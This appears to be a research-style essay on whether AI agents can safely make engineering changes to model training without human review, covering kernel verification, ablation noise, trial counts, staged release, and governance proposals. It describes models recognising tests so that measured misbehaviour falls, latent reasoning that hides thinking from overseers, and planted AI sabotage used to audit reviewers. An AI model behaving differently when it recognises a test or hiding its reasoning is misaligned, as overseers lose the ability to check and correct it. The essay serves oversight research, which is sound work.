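The importance of training data is a weaker reason to call new architectures low-risk than it is for other engineering changes. Mamba and Llama had similar losses, but loss doesn't measure how much reasoning a model can do without text. If a model passes its reasoning along as lists of numbers, a better pretraining dataset won't make those numbers readable.

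In long reinforcement learning runs, the reward and the training settings interact, so asking which matters more can be misleading. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, for example, the choice of regularization mattered far more with a flawed grader than with a reliable one. Engineering work can also change the reward itself, as the faults in reward code at OpenAI and Anthropic show.

Even where data has the larger effect, developers shouldn't necessarily spend all their review time on it. Suppose data flaws and badly chosen settings are equally common, and that a data flaw raises the rate of harmful answers by 40 percentage points and a bad setting by 14. If reviewers catch 90% of the data flaws and none of the bad settings, the average increase remaining after review is 4 points per data flaw and 14 points per bad setting.

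## Can testing catch side effects, and which changes need human review?

Reviewers could catch more bad settings if tests showed how each setting affects a model's behavior. Engineers can check that new code computes the same thing as the old code, compare models trained with and without a change, repeat those runs with different random seeds, and release the result to a few users first.

### Checking that new code does the same calculation

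When an agent rewrites a kernel, engineers usually run the old and new versions on random inputs and compare the results. The two may round differently, so the test accepts differences below a set tolerance.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted mistakes typical of AI-written code in nine kernels. All nine passed the kind of check that common benchmarks use, which tries only one input size. A broader test with many sizes and a more precise reference calculation caught all nine and accepted all 15 correct kernels. One faulty kernel failed on 6 of 10 unusual sizes but on none of 10 ordinary ones. Sarkar chose the mistakes, so the study doesn't show how often agents make them.

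Kernels in public use have bugs too. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels, and even an ideal comparison of outputs could have caught only 47 of them. Some kernels wrote data outside the area that a test inspects, and others depended on whatever happened to be in memory. Six bugs caused errors smaller than the test's tolerance.

In one case, a routine had to recover the variance v of its inputs from a stored value, s = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correct formula is v = 1/s² − ε, but the code added ε and so returned v + 2ε. If ε is 0.00001 and v is 1, the result is 1.00002, which is within any practical tolerance. If v is also 0.00001, the result is three times the correct value. Random test inputs rarely have such a small variance. Vu and Tan add that even a tiny error can compound over millions of training steps.

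They propose running both kernels on algebraic symbols instead of numbers. Each kernel then produces a formula for every output, and an algebra program checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equivalent, as (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y² are. One check covers every possible input value at a given input size, although the program sometimes can't determine whether the formulas match.

The symbolic check treats arithmetic as exact, so it misses rounding differences. This is a weakness in reinforcement learning, where rounding can make the generating and training programs produce different results. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that a kernel combining several operations may keep an intermediate result at 32 bits, while separate kernels would round it to 16 bits. A symbolic check would treat the two versions as equivalent. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement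 Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that two programs with the same weights sometimes ranked different tokens as most likely. A kernel for reinforcement learning therefore also needs a test that directly compares token probabilities between the generating and training programs.

Another common fault is easy to test for. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that the most frequent defect was returning an ordinary number where the correct result was infinity or "not a number". Engineers normally use those values to spot that a training run has gone wrong, and without them the run continues on corrupted data.

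### Comparing training runs

A new optimizer is supposed to produce different weights, so engineers can't test it by checking that the model's outputs stay the same. They can run an ablation, training models with and without the change and scoring both on refusal and honesty as well as loss. To interpret the result, they need to know how much scores differ between two runs of the same setup.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied this with 150 models of 1 billion weights each. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then made two models from each run by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training.

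| What two models share | Correlation of their failures across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining run on the same data changed which prompts worked almost as much as repeating it on different data. The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall. Models from runs with the same random seed still correlated at only 0.844, so fixing the seed helped little.

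Using a single model's average failure rate to estimate the average for its dataset gave a standard error of 3.4 points. If the noise is similar for optimizers, comparing one run of each would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. A difference would then have to be about 14 points, or 2.8 standard errors, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Three runs of each optimizer would lower this to about 8 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 46 runs of each. No developer would repeat its largest pretraining run that often, so such ablations are practical only on small models.

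Comparisons that start from the same pretrained model are less noisy, but the seed can still matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. The usual error bars cover only sampling, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that results varied about twice as much between training runs as those error bars would suggest.

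*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how to report such tests properly. The evaluator first tests an unchanged model twice to see how much the score moves by chance. If the changed model then shows no drift, the evaluator states how large a drift the test could have missed. With Kaplan's 35 questions about harmful requests, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. Halving that minimum takes four times as many questions.

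Kaplan also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the model's rate of acceptable answers about its own interests fell by 1.2 points compared with a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the rate fell by 30.4 points. Harmful data caused this drift, but an engineering change could expose it, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save computing power. Developers should test a model in every mode it will run in.

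The choice of score also matters. Kaplan's earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), found that letting a model stop before its last layers hardly affected its prose but badly damaged its answers to multistep problems. Ranking the optimizations by perplexity also gave a different order than ranking them by judged quality.

### How many trials are enough?

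If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So a model that passes all 3,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model handling 100 million conversations a day would fail in about 100,000 of them.

Detecting that a change has raised the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ takes more trials. The number needed for each model is roughly

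n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

If a team tests 500 harmless changes separately, it should expect about 25 false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm near 5% would raise the number of trials in the third row to about 67,000 per model. Testing the changes together needs only one comparison and can reveal harmful interactions, but it doesn't identify which change caused a problem.

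These numbers assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten requests would be much weaker evidence.

Staged release avoids this problem by using real conversations. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. With 1% of 100 million daily conversations, a 0.1% failure rate produces about 1,000 failures a day, which is enough to detect the problem if somebody recognizes them as failures. Claude's serving faults in 2025 went undetected in small trial deployments. Very rare failures are also likely to be missed. A failure that occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations would appear about once every ten days in the 1% release, but ten times a day after full release.

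Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare unwanted behaviors before a model's release. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behavior, even when that probability is far too small to show up in ordinary testing. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate to as many as 1,000 times more queries. The forecast could miss failures caused by kinds of requests missing from the test queries.

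### Larger models and recognizable tests

Small experiments can also give the wrong answer because an effect grows with scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs but 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times more compute. There are no comparable measurements for most side effects, but the evidence on harmful fine-tuning suggests that they could also grow. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmful medical advice had a much weaker effect on a model with 8 billion weights than on one with 32 billion.

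Frontier models can often tell that they are being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Comparing a model before and after a change removes this problem only if the change does not affect the model's ability to recognize tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves on 10% of all other requests. If it recognizes 20% of tests before a change and 60% afterward, its measured misbehavior falls from 8% to 4%, although its behavior with real users is the same. Kaplan found no sign of such an effect, since the questions that looked most like tests showed just as much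 drift as the others. That study used small models, so it is only mildly reassuring about frontier models.

### Four typical changes

The table applies the evidence so far to four kinds of engineering change. It is not an established standard.

| Change | Can it alter learned behavior? | Does it reduce what people can inspect? | Would a test show a side effect? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
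| Faster kernel with matching outputs | Only through rounding or a hidden bug | No | Usually | Easily in serving, less so in training |
| New learning-rate schedule | Yes, especially after safety training | Probably not | Only a fairly large one | By returning to a checkpoint |
| New optimizer or attention design | Yes, by an unknown amount in large models | Possibly | Only in part | By retraining |
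| Latent reasoning | Yes | Yes | The loss of readable reasoning, but not all its consequences | By retraining |

A faster kernel is the best candidate for full delegation. An agent could deploy one without human approval if the kernel passes a symbolic check and a numerical test with varied inputs, and if the agent can't edit either test. A person would review the cases where the symbolic check was inconclusive. In reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another trains on it, a new kernel in either program would also have to keep token probabilities close to those of the other.

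How much review a learning-rate schedule needs depends largely on when it applies. In pretraining, an agent could choose freely within a range the developer has already tested. After safety training, a higher rate can weaken refusals while improving the task score, so the agent's score should include behavior tests, and a person should approve any rate outside the usual range. *Beyond Precision* found that smaller updates suppress the mismatch between the training and inference programs in reinforcement learning. A kernel that was stable under one schedule may therefore be unstable under another, and the team should retest it when the schedule changes.

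Agents can reasonably run small experiments with new optimizers and new forms of attention, which a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. A person should decide whether to use the result in a large run, because undoing that choice would require retraining the model. That person would need ablations from several seeds, a calculation of the new design's opaque serial depth, and a check that existing interpretability tools still work. The ablations would still detect only large effects on behavior.

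An agent should not decide whether to adopt latent reasoning, because no test score can determine whether losing readable reasoning is acceptable. The company's leadership and safety staff would have to decide this, preferably with outside scrutiny.

Deciding which changes need human review shouldn't rely on an agent's own description of them. A program could recalculate opaque serial depth after every change to the model's code and alert a person if it rises. Changes to code that delivers rewards, data or instructions need their own review, however minor they look.

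### Proposals for governing delegation

Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They propose that companies track automation and its effects with 14 metrics. One is a list of the actions that AI systems may take and the approval each requires. Another is the share of AI-generated work that has defects, reported separately for each level of review. These metrics could show whether a sorting like the one above works in practice, but many of them reveal a problem only after it has occurred.

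Others favor fixed limits, or red lines. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on red lines. One proposed red line, from a meeting of AI scientists in Beijing, is that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Taken literally, this would require human approval for every faster kernel Claude writes for training the next Claude.

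The interviewees raised three objections to precise limits: they tend to stop tracking the danger they were meant to represent, compliance is hard to verify, and they can come too early or too late. Almost all the interviewees favored transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. One interviewee named a more specific warning sign, a model that no longer works through a chain of thought. Using this as a red line would avoid much of the first objection, because losing the chain of thought is closely tied to a real loss of oversight, and opaque serial depth provides a way to measure the change.

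In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines on risk thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and lower-risk research directions. If a threshold were crossed, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. IFP also wants companies to voluntarily disclose how often people review each type of task. It does not say which engineering changes are low-risk, though its proposed guidelines would be a natural place to do so.

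Companies' policies mostly require action when a model becomes more capable. Chan and colleagues describe OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement as a model that helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, called for a full reassessment when a model's gains matched a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A switch to latent reasoning that left capability unchanged would not meet OpenAI's threshold or Anthropic's first condition. A rule could instead require new tests after particular kinds of change. Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run is one such change, because it may need its own search for jailbreaks even if the data is the same.

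The strictest proposals would restrict the research itself. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, proposed an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence. A size limit alone weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same computing power achieves nine times as much after two years. But a research ban would be even harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, because small experiments need few chips. It also addresses the speed of progress more than side effects, which can come from a change that doesn't make a model more capable.

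### Does human review become a formality?

The most practical objection to human review is that it slows the work and soon becomes a formality. One professor told Field and colleagues that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies will try to remove people from the process. Chan and colleagues warn that approval may be perfunctory, regardless of the official rules.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that people can evaluate work while it continues and intervene only if they find a problem, so review doesn't have to delay the work. This suits kernels in serving code, which engineers can quickly replace, but it is less suitable for a new optimizer, because each day of training before someone intervenes may have to be repeated.

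Sorting changes also gives reviewers more time for the ones that need judgment. Reviewing 500 changes for half an hour each takes 250 hours. If automated tests can handle 480 of them, reviewers can spend five hours on each of the other 20 and finish in 100 hours. This only saves time if the tests are good enough, and a company under pressure could label too many changes as routine.

Companies can check whether review has become a formality. Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's oversight catches it. If reviewers approve 18 of 20 planted faults, their approval is weak evidence that a change is sound.

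A company could also randomly assign human review to some of the changes that have passed their tests. If review halves a defect rate of 2%, about 2,300 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the reviewed changes had just as many defects as the others, the company could drop that review and use the time for changes that its tests can't assess.
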